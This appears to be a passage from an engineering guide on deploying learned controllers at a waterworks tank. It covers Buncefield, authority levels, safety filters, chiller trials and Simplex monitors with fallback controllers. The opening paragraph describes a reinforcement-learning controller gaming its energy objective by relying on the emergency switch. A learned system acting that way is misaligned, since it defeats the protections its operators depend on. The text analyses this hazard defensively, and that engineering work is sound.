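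In the worst case, the learned controller comes to rely on the switch for normal operation. If engineers train it in a simulator that includes the switch, and its objective counts only electricity, the best-scoring policy may be to run no pumps until the level reaches 1.0 m and the switch starts them. The switch would then act almost every day. A white paper on IEC 61511 from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) puts the limit for low-demand operation at one demand a year. Above that rate, the simple multiplication is no longer valid. With daily demands, the tank would run dry about as often as the switch breaks, once in 50 years, unless staff stepped in. Engineers can prevent this by giving every activation of the switch a large penalty in training and investigating each one in operation as a fault.

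**Do the protections share anything?** A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several protections at once. Suppose the alarm and the switch use the same power supply, and half of the switch's failures come from that supply. They then fail together on about 1 demand in 180, compared with 1 in 1,000 if their failures were independent.

The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire on 11 December 2005 shows how this happens, though no machine learning was involved. This account comes from *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. A tank was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck at 03:05. The tank's three high-level alarms all depended on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have shut the inlet valves, but it was inoperable. Petrol began to spill from the roof by 05:37, and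 more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year. Not every failure was a demand on the safety function, because the tank wasn't always close to full. But an assumed rate of one gauge failure in ten years would have been too low by a factor of about 500.

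Separate sensors help, but they may not be enough. Marszal notes that two instruments with separate connections to the same process can clog simultaneously for the same reason. His rule of thumb for two functions in one control system is to separate the sensors, the input and output cards and the actuators, and share only the central processor. By his calculations, the pair can then reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000. He also warns that a standby controller doesn't count as independent of the main one, because the two share parts and firmware and the standby takes over only if something detects the fault.

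People can be a common cause too. At Buncefield, the supervisors used the alarms to control filling, and sometimes let the level go past the "high" alarm because storage space was short. Staff get little warning from an alarm they expect to hear. The same could happen with the tank. Suppose its alarm sounds at 2.0 m, which the old rule never reaches unless something is wrong. A learned controller with a lower limit of 1.5 m would set it off on ordinary evenings. If the operator moves the alarm to 1.4 m to stop the noise, staff have 13 minutes at peak consumption before the switch has to act, instead of 33. A failure rate of 1 in 10 is then harder to believe, even though the alarm's wiring hasn't changed.

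An independent safety function gives no protection if it is disabled or left faulty, as happened at Buncefield. The high-level switch there had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and didn't fit it, so the switch was left effectively inoperable after testing. The previous switch on the same tank was known to be faulty from early April 2004, but the tank stayed in use until a replacement arrived on 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months.

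Short bypasses also add up. If staff at the waterworks disable the switch for 12 days a year during maintenance, it is unavailable for an extra 3.3% of the time, and its PFD rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 23. A learned controller can make this worse, because staff have a reason to turn off a switch that keeps interrupting the controller's savings, much as Boeing disabled the control-column cut-out that got in the way of MCAS. Lundteigen says operators should always compensate with other measures while a safety function is out of service. At the waterworks, the obvious measure is to go back to the old pump rule until the switch works again.

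Buncefield also shows why operators need to check the four premises together. The faulty gauge and switch each looked tolerable because the other was there. The regulators found that the unreliable gauge made the site depend more on the switch, and that the inoperable switch made it depend more on the gauge.

### The case for learned safety functions

Critics of strict separation say it wastes the potential of machine learning. The switch responds only to a single current reading, so it can't fill the tank before a long peak in demand, as software with a forecast could.

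Simple protections also intervene when they don't need to. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated robot arm, trained by reinforcement learning, that shares its workspace with a person. The institute wrapped the learned controller in runtime checks and ran 10,000 test scenarios. Every check made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. But the checks sometimes stopped the robot when it would have finished safely without them. The institute judged the lost productivity acceptable. It developed the checks for Hitachi and tested them only in simulation, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

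A better argument for allowing learned functions in safety systems is that today's objections to them may prove temporary, as much the same objections to programmable controllers did. In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems at all. Lundteigen recounts that they found relays easier to understand and verify, and worried that software faults could stay hidden for years and that changes would introduce new ones. Programmable safety controllers are now routine, and they can report their own faults and handle plants too complex for relays.

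The comparison with programmable controllers is limited. Engineers made those controllers acceptable by writing explicit specifications, restricting the programming languages and checking the code. These methods rely on a program that someone can read, which a learned function doesn't have. The ISO/IEC report also warns that if a learned function keeps learning in service, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Fraunhofer IKS, which works on making AI dependable, says that AI functions can't yet give the reliability guarantees that safe operation needs.

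A learned safety function would also have few real emergencies to train on. At 0.1 demands a year, ten years of records from the tank contain about one. Engineers can simulate more, but then the function is only as good as their idea of what an emergency looks like. The switch needs no examples because its threshold is fixed at 1.0 m.

Learned safety functions make the most sense where no simple measurement can detect the hazard, such as when a system must spot a person in a camera image. Without them, there may be no automatic protection in these cases. Myklebust and colleagues show a design, adapted from the ISO/IEC report, in which a supervisory component checks whether the AI's outputs are within a safe range and switches to a simpler backup if they are not. This still requires that someone can define the safe range and that the backup works.

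At the waterworks, the level is easy to measure, so the operator has little to gain from replacing the switch. The operator can still use the forecasts in a separate early warning to prompt staff to fill the tank before a dangerous evening. If the warning cuts demands on the switch from 0.5 to 0.25 a year, the calculated risk halves. If the warning stops working, the switch alone still provides the protection claimed in the safety case, provided the operator based that case on the full 0.5 demands a year.

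## How much control to hand over, and through which connection

An early-warning forecast can't start or stop the example tank's pumps, so a bad forecast does no harm until someone acts on it. If the same software commands the pumps directly, a mistake at peak consumption can lower the level from 2.5 m to the emergency switch at 1.0 m in 50 minutes. The two arrangements differ in authority, the set of actions a controller can carry out without anyone else's approval. The operator chooses the authority separately from the model and can expand or reduce it without retraining.

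### Four steps of authority

In read-only analysis, the software turns plant data into forecasts or warnings, as ERCOT's two tools do. In an advisory role, it recommends an action and staff decide whether to take it. With setpoint authority, it changes the existing controller's targets within limits. With direct command, it operates the pumps, valves or breakers itself.

Suppose setpoint authority at the tank lets the software choose a start level between 2.0 and 3.0 m and a stop level between 3.5 and 5.2 m. A wrong output then has these effects:

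| Authority | Wrong output | What happens, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | The forecast misses an evening peak | Nothing changes, and the old rule runs the pumps as before |
| Advice to staff | "Keep both pumps off", at 2.5 m and peak consumption | The level passes 1.35 m 38 minutes after staff agree |
| Setpoints within limits | A start level of 2.0 m just before a peak | Both pumps start at 2.0 m, with 67 minutes of reserve instead of 83 |
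| Direct command | Both pumps off, at 2.5 m and peak consumption | The level passes 1.35 m in 38 minutes, and nobody had to agree |

Limiting the learned controller to advice gives someone a chance to catch a mistake before the pumps are turned off, but if no one does, the water falls just as fast. Setpoint authority limits the damage because the PLC still runs the pumps, and the worst setpoint reduces the reserve by a fifth. That loss is more serious with one pump out, because at peak consumption a tank at 2.0 m lasts 3 hours 20 minutes, compared with 4 hours 10 minutes at 2.5 m. Setpoint authority also prevents the PLC and the learned controller from sending the pumps different commands at 2.4 m.

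Giving the software less authority may reduce savings less than critics expect. On the evening described earlier, with steady consumption of 600 m³/h and cheaper electricity from 22:00, direct command with a 1.5 m limit saved €33. With setpoint authority, the software can choose a start level of 2.2 m and a stop level of 3.5 m. The PLC then runs both pumps from 19:55 to 21:00, and the tank is down to 2.3 m when the price drops, which saves €21. The €12 difference comes from the extra 0.8 m of water left in the tank. A wider range of permitted setpoints, allowing a start level of 1.5 m and a stop level of 2.4 m, would recover the €12 without direct command.

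Google's data centres also saved a lot of energy before the software had direct control. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers at first decided whether to follow the software's recommendations, and that arrangement cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. Google then let the algorithm run the cooling at several sites. 9to5Google reports that the operators had asked for this because they wanted finer, more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. Their request was reasonable, because software that decides every 5 minutes makes 288 recommendations a day, and few people would review them all properly.

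CISA, by contrast, advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. Setpoint authority is a reasonable compromise for a slow process like the tank, because staff approve the range once and the PLC enforces it at every decision.

The steps don't cover every way of attaching a learned controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) also describes software that tunes the constants of an existing PID loop. A tuner doesn't command the valve directly, but a constant set too high can make the valve swing back and forth. An operator should therefore limit those constants just as they would limit commands.

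### Limits, run times and masks

The simplest bound on authority is a fixed limit, such as the 2.0 m minimum for the start level. The PLC should enforce it, because a limit inside the learned controller can disappear when that software develops a fault or someone updates it. The PLC can easily guarantee a limit on a command by checking the number before using it. A limit on a result, such as "the water must stay above 1.5 m", is harder to guarantee because the result also depends on consumption and on whether the pumps work, so the software has to predict whether a command will break the limit.

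A rate limit caps how far a command can move in a given time. If the start level can fall by at most 0.1 m an hour, a faulty controller needs five hours to lower it from 2.5 to 2.0 m, which gives staff most of a shift to notice. At the tank, the limit should apply only to reductions, because with the same cap on increases, raising the start level from 2.0 to 3.0 m before a dangerous evening would take ten hours.

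*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) builds a softer rate limit into the choice of action. It searches for the action with the best predicted long-term result after subtracting penalties for moving actuators quickly and for straying from the plant's records. In simulations of a reactor start-up and a paper machine, its average result was better than the best run in the historical data. But a large enough predicted gain can outweigh a penalty, so the PLC still needs a hard cap.

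Minimum run and rest times protect equipment. If each pump has to run for at least 30 minutes and then rest for at least 30, it starts at most 24 times a day, compared with 144 for a controller that switches every 5 minutes. However, these limits also make mistakes last longer. When consumption is lowest, both pumps together raise the level by 0.9 m in half an hour, so the controller mustn't start them together above 4.9 m. At peak consumption, the level falls by 0.9 m in half an hour with both pumps off, so the controller mustn't stop both below 2.25 m if the level is to stay above 1.35 m.

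Engineers can turn that last rule into a mask, which removes forbidden actions from the list before the controller chooses. Below 2.25 m, the mask would remove "no pumps".

These devices can conflict. Suppose the controller stops both pumps at 2.4 m and a main then bursts, raising the outflow to 1,500 m³/h. Ten minutes later the level is 1.9 m. The mask now forbids leaving both pumps off, but the rest time forbids starting either one, so the controller has no permitted action. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule to override. Here it should be the rest time, because letting the tank run empty would be worse than wearing the motor.

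### Safety filters

A safety filter takes the action a controller proposes, uses a model to predict its effect, and replaces it if necessary with the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out the main types as small optimisation problems. A simple version, for a proposed action u_prop, is

minimise (u − u_prop)² subject to b(x′) ≥ (1 − a) · b(x)

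Here x is the current state, x′ is the state the model predicts after action u, and b is the distance from the limit. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that distance the controller can use in one step.

For the tank, let u be the number of pumps running, b the level minus 1.5 m, and a = 0.3. The model is

next level = level + (600 · u − consumption) / 6,000

because the floor area is 500 m² and there are 12 decisions an hour. At peak consumption, five minutes without pumps lowers the level by 15 cm, which is 30% of the distance to the limit when the level is 2.0 m. The filter therefore accepts "no pumps" down to 2.0 m. Below that it runs at least one pump, and below 1.67 m it runs both.

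The filter works only if the model is right about the pumps, the consumption and the level. Suppose the model assumes two working pumps, but one is out. The filter waits until the level falls to 1.67 m before commanding both to start. Only one starts, and the level falls below 1.5 m about 17 minutes later. If a level sensor shared by the filter and the controller reads too high, both act on the wrong level, so a filter that shares the sensor isn't an independent layer of protection.

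Correcting the number of pumps in the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because this filter looks only one step ahead. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a state can satisfy every limit now and still lead to a breach that no action can prevent. A predictive safety filter plans many steps ahead. It accepts a proposed action only if it can use the model to find a plan that starts with that action, stays within the limits throughout, and ends in a state that a simple controller can keep safe from then on. With one pump out and a two-and-a-half-hour peak ahead, the tank will lose 1.5 m regardless. A safe plan exists only if the level is at least 3.0 m when the peak begins, so a filter with a good forecast would start pumping beforehand, even at the high price.

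For a plant as simple as the tank, engineers could instead compute every safe state in advance. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it is infeasible for a plant with dozens of variables.

**Allowing for model error.** Engineers can make the filter more cautious by subtracting a margin from the predicted distance. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* that a margin that is too small may not protect the plant, while one that is too large makes the filter overcautious or leaves it with no solution. At the tank, if consumption is 300 m³/h higher than the model assumes, the prediction is off by 5 cm per step, which a 5 cm margin covers. A 10 cm margin would cover twice that error, but at peak consumption even two pumps raise the level by only 5 cm per step, so no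 action would pass the test below 1.67 m.

Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints as a solution. These let the filter break the condition, but with a penalty so large that it does so only when it has no alternative. At the tank, the filter would then run both pumps, which is the desired response.

The method from Trakas and colleagues starts with a large margin that engineers already know is safe and reduces it as evidence builds up. In their worked example, a score starts at 1, rises by 5% after each prediction error within the smaller margin, and falls by 45% after each larger one. The smaller margin becomes acceptable when the score reaches 20, which takes 62 good predictions in a row. At the tank that is just over five hours, so one quiet night could be enough to justify the smaller margin. The method also requires a bound on how much the risk can rise later, and it would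 be hard to set one that covers a burst main. The researchers tested the method on simulated robots.

**Filters learned from data.** When a plant is too complex for a hand-built filter, researchers can train one. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a learned filter whose threshold for taking over changes with its recent prediction errors. In simulations, this filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, but its guarantee is soft, meaning violations are still possible.

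Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, take another approach. They trained controllers on records from a simulated polymer reactor, then fitted a second network to predict the cost of each action. Cost here meant the distance from the target concentration and temperature. Before an action reaches the reactor, the software shifts it in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

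a_new = a − η · ∇ĉ(s, a)

Here a is the action, s is the state of the reactor, ĉ is the predicted cost, and η sets the size of the shift. The network's structure makes the predicted cost a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the action, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point.

A model that predicts well can still be a poor guide to what an action will do. An ordinary network predicted costs much more accurately than the convex one, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20. But the convex network gave steadier corrections, and the reactor ended up closer to its targets. The two networks often recommended changing the coolant temperature in opposite directions.

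Durkin and colleagues scored the controllers on a scale where 0 was the worst run in the original records and 100 the best. A controller that merely imitated the records scored 39.5 without correction and 71.3 with it. Correction barely changed the score of a stronger reinforcement-learning controller, which went from 92.0 to 92.3. During start-up, correction lowered that controller's average slightly, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised the score of its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1.

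That improvement in the worst case is useful, but the word "safe" in the title is too strong. The cost function measures distance from the targets and includes no limit on reactor temperature. In one scenario the correction made a sluggish controller overshoot, and limiting the overshoot required tuning η. An operator could use the method to improve proposed actions, then apply hard limits to the result.

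### The chiller-plant trials

DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested many of these devices on two working chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several university buildings, and the other a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) are unusually frank about what went wrong.

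The partners modified the building management system so it could switch between its normal rules and recommendations from the learned controller. The rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only when Trane flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules if the learned controller broke a limit by too much, produced no action, or gave recommendations that made either side uncomfortable. The building management system also checked each action and could change it.

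Every 5 minutes the software chose 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. Each had a fixed range, such as 40 to 52 °F for a chiller. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations that respected the limits on actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and later measurements for each combination, and the software discarded any combination predicted to break a limit. Where the ten predictions differed, it left a wider margin below or above the limit. It usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but about 5% of the time it tried a promising one with less certain predictions, to collect data.

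The software had to respect 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations (the resulting measurements). The facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules depended on values the managers had chosen, and the rules interacted. Sometimes the combination left no allowed action, and the engineers had to work out with Trane which constraints conflicted.

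They found other mistakes by comparing the two controllers' decisions. The existing controller sometimes took actions that the constraints did not allow the learned one to take. Some observation limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The waterworks could look for such mistakes before going live by checking a year of the old rule's logs against the proposed limits. Wherever the old rule breaks a limit, either the limit is wrong or the old rule has a problem nobody had noticed.

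**Model unit tests.** The team had less than a year of data from the existing controller, whose fixed rules had left many settings unchanged throughout. The weather and the building's cooling needs explained most of the variation in energy use, so a model trained on that data could predict energy use well without using the settings, which would make it useless for choosing them.

Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this, so the engineers wrote tests based on what they knew of the plant. One test changed a chiller setpoint of 42 °F by half a degree and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. Another changed the number of chillers. Two chillers use more energy than one at low load and less at high load. The engineers combined a few dozen such tests into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they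 cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

Predictions of the tank level need similar tests. With consumption at 600 m³/h, the level predicted for an hour later should be 1.2 m higher with one pump running than with none. If the model predicts almost no difference, it has learned the town's daily routine but not the effect of the pumps.

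**Taking back some control.** Chillers shouldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the software had to predict whether the others could handle the load for the next two hours. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run and left the faster decisions to the model. They kept the chillers' starting order out of the experiment because its effects last for weeks.

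At each site, the two controllers alternated daily for three months. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the existing one at one site and 13% less at the other. The comparison was fair because engineers had tuned Trane's rules beforehand. The learned controller met the observation constraints most of the time and broke them about as often as the existing controller did.

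This is good evidence that a learned controller with bounded authority can save energy in a real building. It is weaker evidence on safety, because a similar rate of violations doesn't mean they were equally severe, and the building system's checks backed up both controllers. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment has the least spare capacity. Luo and colleagues also couldn't test which of their precautions mattered, because trying each one separately would have taken too long.

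A learned controller can end up meeting a limit only because a sensor is wrong. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the maximum was 45 °F. The controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the pipe at 45 °F and saved energy. If a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would send out water at 47 °F, 2 °F above the maximum.

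Trane later bought BrainBox AI, whose software adjusts heating and cooling without staff approval. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that energy use fell by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, with deployment planned across more than 30 sites. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a system that combines a learned model with predictive control and saved up to 19% in early tests. The companies don't include violation counts with these figures, so the older trials remain more informative about safety.

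An operator should ask for violations to be reported separately for each limit, because an overall score can hide them. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learned controller with rule-based control of the chillers at an Australian university. The learned controller delivered 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, against 8.03 for the rules, and followed the load more closely. But it broke the lower limit on chiller loading more often, for short periods when little cooling was needed.

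### One-way data and the return path

Read-only analysis and advice require data to leave the plant, but nothing has to come back over the network, because staff carry out the advice themselves. CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network to AI systems without giving them persistent access to the network. At the waterworks, an on-site computer could send the tank level, pump status and consumption to an outside server every 5 minutes.

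Alternatively, the operator can let the supplier log in and read the historian. Anyone who steals the supplier's password gets the same access, and may also be able to reach PLCs that accept commands from any sender. Attacks on infrastructure by people using AI tools rose in late 2026, so permanent remote access has become harder to justify.

CISA warns that collecting plant data in one place can help attackers plan a more precise attack. The waterworks should therefore push out only the data the model needs, which doesn't include network drawings or the PLC's program.

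If the model is allowed to change setpoints, the new values need a route back to the plant. A gateway computer between the business network and the plant can fetch the two setpoints, the start level and the stop level, from the outside server and pass them to the PLC. Because the gateway opens the connection, the server has no permanent route into the plant. Rockwell Automation's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* summarises one of the NCSC's principles similarly, as outbound-only traffic and access granted only when needed.

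An "outbound-only" connection still lets data in through the server's reply, because the term only describes which side opens the connection. An attacker who controls the server can put a false setpoint in that reply, so the limits in the PLC matter as much as the network design. With those limits, the attacker can lower the start level to 2.0 m but no further, provided nobody can change the limits through the same connection.

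### Local or cloud, and what happens when the link fails

At Google's data centres, cloud software checked its chosen actions against the operators' safety constraints before sending them to the local control system, which checked them again (DeepMind, 2018). Operators can also run the model on a server at the plant, and CISA notes that some modern PLCs can run small pre-trained models themselves.

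The choice depends partly on how much delay the process can tolerate. The chiller controller had to decide within one minute of receiving its data. At the tank, a minute's delay at peak consumption lowers the water level by 3 cm, which hardly matters. A fast pressure loop may need a response within a second, so a learned controller that commands its valve directly should run on site.

Cloud hosting also makes the plant depend on an outside service. Some OT devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work, so CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on site or without a continuous connection. The supply contract is the place to settle this.

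The consequences of a link failure depend on the kind of authority granted. Suppose the link drops at peak consumption, just after a direct command to run no pumps. If the PLC keeps following that command, the level falls by 1.8 m an hour until the emergency switch acts. With setpoint authority, the PLC keeps the last start level and continues to run the pumps. In both cases, each command should carry a time stamp and expire. If it expires after 15 minutes, the tank loses at most 45 cm before the PLC returns to its own rule.

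Old data can be more dangerous than no data because the system appears to work normally. A tank level reading that is an hour old could be wrong by 1.8 m. The chiller software filled short gaps with earlier readings, and engineers could set how far back it looked. For the tank, a 10-minute limit would keep the error to 30 cm at peak consumption. Once a reading is older than that, the learned controller should stop issuing setpoints.

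The last of the NCSC's eight principles is to have a plan for isolating the plant from outside connections. Staff at the waterworks could rehearse theirs by unplugging the link on a quiet afternoon with the tank at 4.5 m, which is enough water for two and a half hours even at peak consumption.

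## Fallback when the learned controller is withdrawn

The fallback is the control arrangement that runs the pumps after staff at the waterworks unplug the link to the outside server. It takes over whether the learned controller has crashed, lost its connection or made staff uneasy.

Unlike a shutdown, a fallback keeps the plant working. Manual operation can serve as a fallback if the site has enough people to work the equipment themselves. A shutdown helps only if it leaves the plant in a safe state, where nobody comes to harm even if no controller does anything further.

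The example tank has no safe state of this kind. Starting at 4.5 m, it runs dry after two and a half hours of peak consumption if both pumps are off, and overflows after 43 minutes in the quietest hours if both are on. The fallback therefore has to be a working controller, and the obvious candidate is the old rule in the PLC.

If the learned controller can only change setpoints, the PLC just has to restore the original levels. If it commands the pumps directly, they may be off when it fails, so the timing of the handover matters much more.

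### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have had a standard design for this since 1994, the Simplex architecture. Researchers first proposed it as a way to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. It has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has shown to be safe, and a simple baseline controller that engineers trust. A monitor decides which of them controls the plant. At each control step:

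1. The monitor reads the state of the plant and the action the advanced controller proposes.
2. It predicts where that action would take the plant by the next step.
3. If the baseline could still keep the plant safe from there, the action goes through.
4. If not, the baseline takes over and stays in control until the plant meets a separate condition for switching back.

Asking whether the baseline could still recover is stricter than asking whether the plant is safe now. At 1.2 m the example tank is still supplying the town. But if the pumps take 10 minutes to start, the level will be 0.9 m at peak consumption before any new water arrives. (A safety filter adjusts individual actions, whereas a Simplex monitor takes the whole controller out of the loop.)

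Damare, Roy and colleagues, in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the rule formally. Let U be the set of unsafe states, and let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the baseline can take over and keep the plant out of U indefinitely. If the plant is in state x, the advanced controller proposes action u, and a control step lasts η, the monitor must switch whenever

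Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅  or  Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

The left-hand condition holds if the action could put the plant in an unsafe state at any time during the step. The right-hand condition holds if the plant could end the step in a state the baseline can't recover from.

If the plant starts in R, it never reaches U, however bad the advanced controller is. If an action passes the test, the plant is still in R at the end of the step, and the monitor can apply the same test again. If the action fails, the baseline takes over from the current state, which is in R, and by the definition of R it keeps the plant safe from there.

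The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so the design suits a neural network that nobody can interpret. However, the proof holds only if the engineers have worked out R correctly.

### How low the tank can go

Earlier calculations treated the pumps as starting instantly. Suppose they take 10 minutes to deliver water, because their valves open slowly to avoid a pressure surge. Suppose also that the aim is to keep the level above 1.0 m, so that the hard-wired switch never has to act.

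With the pumps off and consumption at 900 m³/h, the level falls by 0.03 m a minute. In the worst case, the learned controller stops working just after it has turned the pumps off. Its next decision is due 5 minutes later and doesn't arrive. A watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback if no signal arrives in time, allows another 5 minutes. The pumps then need their 10 minutes. In those 20 minutes the tank loses 0.6 m, so the monitor has to switch at 1.6 m or higher.

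The general formula is

switching level = 1.0 + (c / A) · t + max(0, c − q) / A · T

Here c is consumption, A is the floor area, t is the total delay in hours and q is what the available pumps deliver. T is how long consumption stays high once the pumps are running. The last term is zero if the pumps can keep up with consumption.

| Situation | Lost during the delay | Lost with pumps running | Switch at or above |
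|---|---|---|---|
| Peak consumption, both pumps available | 0.6 m | 0 m | 1.6 m |
| Burst main, 1,500 m³/h, crew closes it an hour after the pumps start | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Peak consumption for three more hours, one pump out for repair | 0.6 m | 1.8 m | 3.4 m |

Even in the top row, the 1.5 m lower limit from the earlier examples is too low. Raising that limit to 1.6 m would cost only €1.50 on the evening when the learned controller saved €33. If the operator wants to stay above Kley-Holsteg's critical limit of 1.35 m, the monitor has to switch at 1.95 m.

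The delays are partly a design choice. If commands expire 15 minutes after they are sent, as in the earlier link-failure example, the PLC reacts 5 minutes later than this watchdog would, and the switching level has to rise to 1.75 m. A monitor in the PLC that reads the level every second and starts the pumps itself doesn't need to wait for a missed decision, so it could let the level fall to 1.3 m and still keep it above 1.0 m.

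### Finding the recoverable states of a more complex plant

The tank has one level and two pumps, so an engineer can find its recoverable states with a calculator. For a small grid described by ten interacting voltages and currents, Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero everywhere else. Under baseline control it also has to satisfy

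ḣ(x) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and σ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero, so the baseline can't carry the plant across the boundary. Any state with a positive h is recoverable.

The monitor estimates h one step ahead from h's current value and rates of change. It then subtracts the estimate's largest possible error and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the plant gets too close to the edge of the range where that error bound is valid. This takes much less computation than finding every state the plant could reach, because the monitor only has to evaluate a polynomial.

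Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small grid with its own solar panels, battery and diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The baseline was a droop controller, a standard device that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in the power flowing through it.

To see whether the monitor was overcautious, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the fallback controller an average of about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. The real network brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the droop controller, and never triggered the monitor in 100 runs.

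The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states for ones that would make the network fail, and found five. The network broke the voltage limit from all five when it ran alone, but never with the monitor in place. The search shows why 100 clean runs are weak evidence about rare failures.

The guarantee covers the model of the microgrid, which had no sensor noise or other uncertainty. The battery also stayed in one mode throughout each run, because switching between charging and discharging changes the equations, and the method doesn't yet handle that. The tank has the same problem on a smaller scale, because when a pump is out for repair, the switching level for a three-hour peak rises from 1.6 to 3.4 m, and a monitor that hasn't been updated will still use 1.6 m.

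Many old plants have a baseline controller that works but has never been proved safe. In a variant called black-box Simplex, the monitor checks the baseline's plan each time instead of relying on an advance proof. The baseline generates a sequence of commands starting from the state in which the learned controller's next action would leave the plant. If the monitor's model predicts that the sequence keeps the plant safe and ends in a state where it can safely stay, the monitor stores the sequence and allows the action. Otherwise, it blocks the action and runs the last sequence it stored.

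At the tank, a plan might be to start the one working pump and run it until the peak ends. A poor baseline then costs money, because the monitor rejects more of the learned controller's actions, but it doesn't endanger the plant as long as the model is right. However, the monitor becomes more complicated, and someone has to verify it too.

### Two machines that used it

Nesti and colleagues built the Simplex architecture into two physical machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which has to move constantly to keep the pole upright. A small neural network balanced it, with an ordinary linear controller as the baseline. The monitor calculated an instability index,

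xᵀPx

where x holds the two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix computed from the baseline's behaviour. The index is 0 when the pole is upright and still. Below 1, the baseline can recover the pole. When someone pushed the pole and the network started to make things worse, the monitor switched to the baseline, which steadied the pole until the index fell to 0.1. The network then took over again.

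The monitor also switched to the fallback controller if the network's output was late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, which left only 0.02 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control step.

Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step-ahead prediction that the formal rule requires, because computing time was tight and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. They never saw this cause a problem. The same shortcut is riskier for the tank, because if its monitor checks only the present level, and only every 5 minutes, the water can fall to 1.45 m before the monitor detects that it has dropped below 1.6 m.

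The other machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor. Its baseline capped the speed near obstacles and stopped the rover if it got too close. A person then had to approve a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop, because the monitor slowed it near the walls.

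These tests show that the design works on real hardware, but they involved few runs and did not measure how often it would fail over years of use. Both controllers ran on one chip, separated by software from Accelerat, a company to which three of the researchers have ties. A fault in the chip or its power supply would stop both controllers. A waterworks can avoid this at little cost because its PLC is already a separate device.

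### "It ran safely for twenty years"

The existing controller is a good candidate for the fallback because staff can read its program, most of its faults have had time to show up, and it costs nothing to buy. Engineers often also cite its twenty years of safe operation, which is limited statistical evidence. By the 3/N rule, twenty years without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 0.15 a year. The record is also relevant only if the controller will have the same equipment and starting states as before, and if people still maintain and understand it.

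The tank with one pump out fails the test on equipment. The old rule starts the remaining pump only when the level drops to 2.5 m. At peak consumption, the level falls to 2.2 m while the pump starts up, and then by another 1.8 m if the peak continues for three hours. That leaves 0.4 m, enough for another 40 minutes of peak consumption. The hard-wired switch still has no other pump to start.

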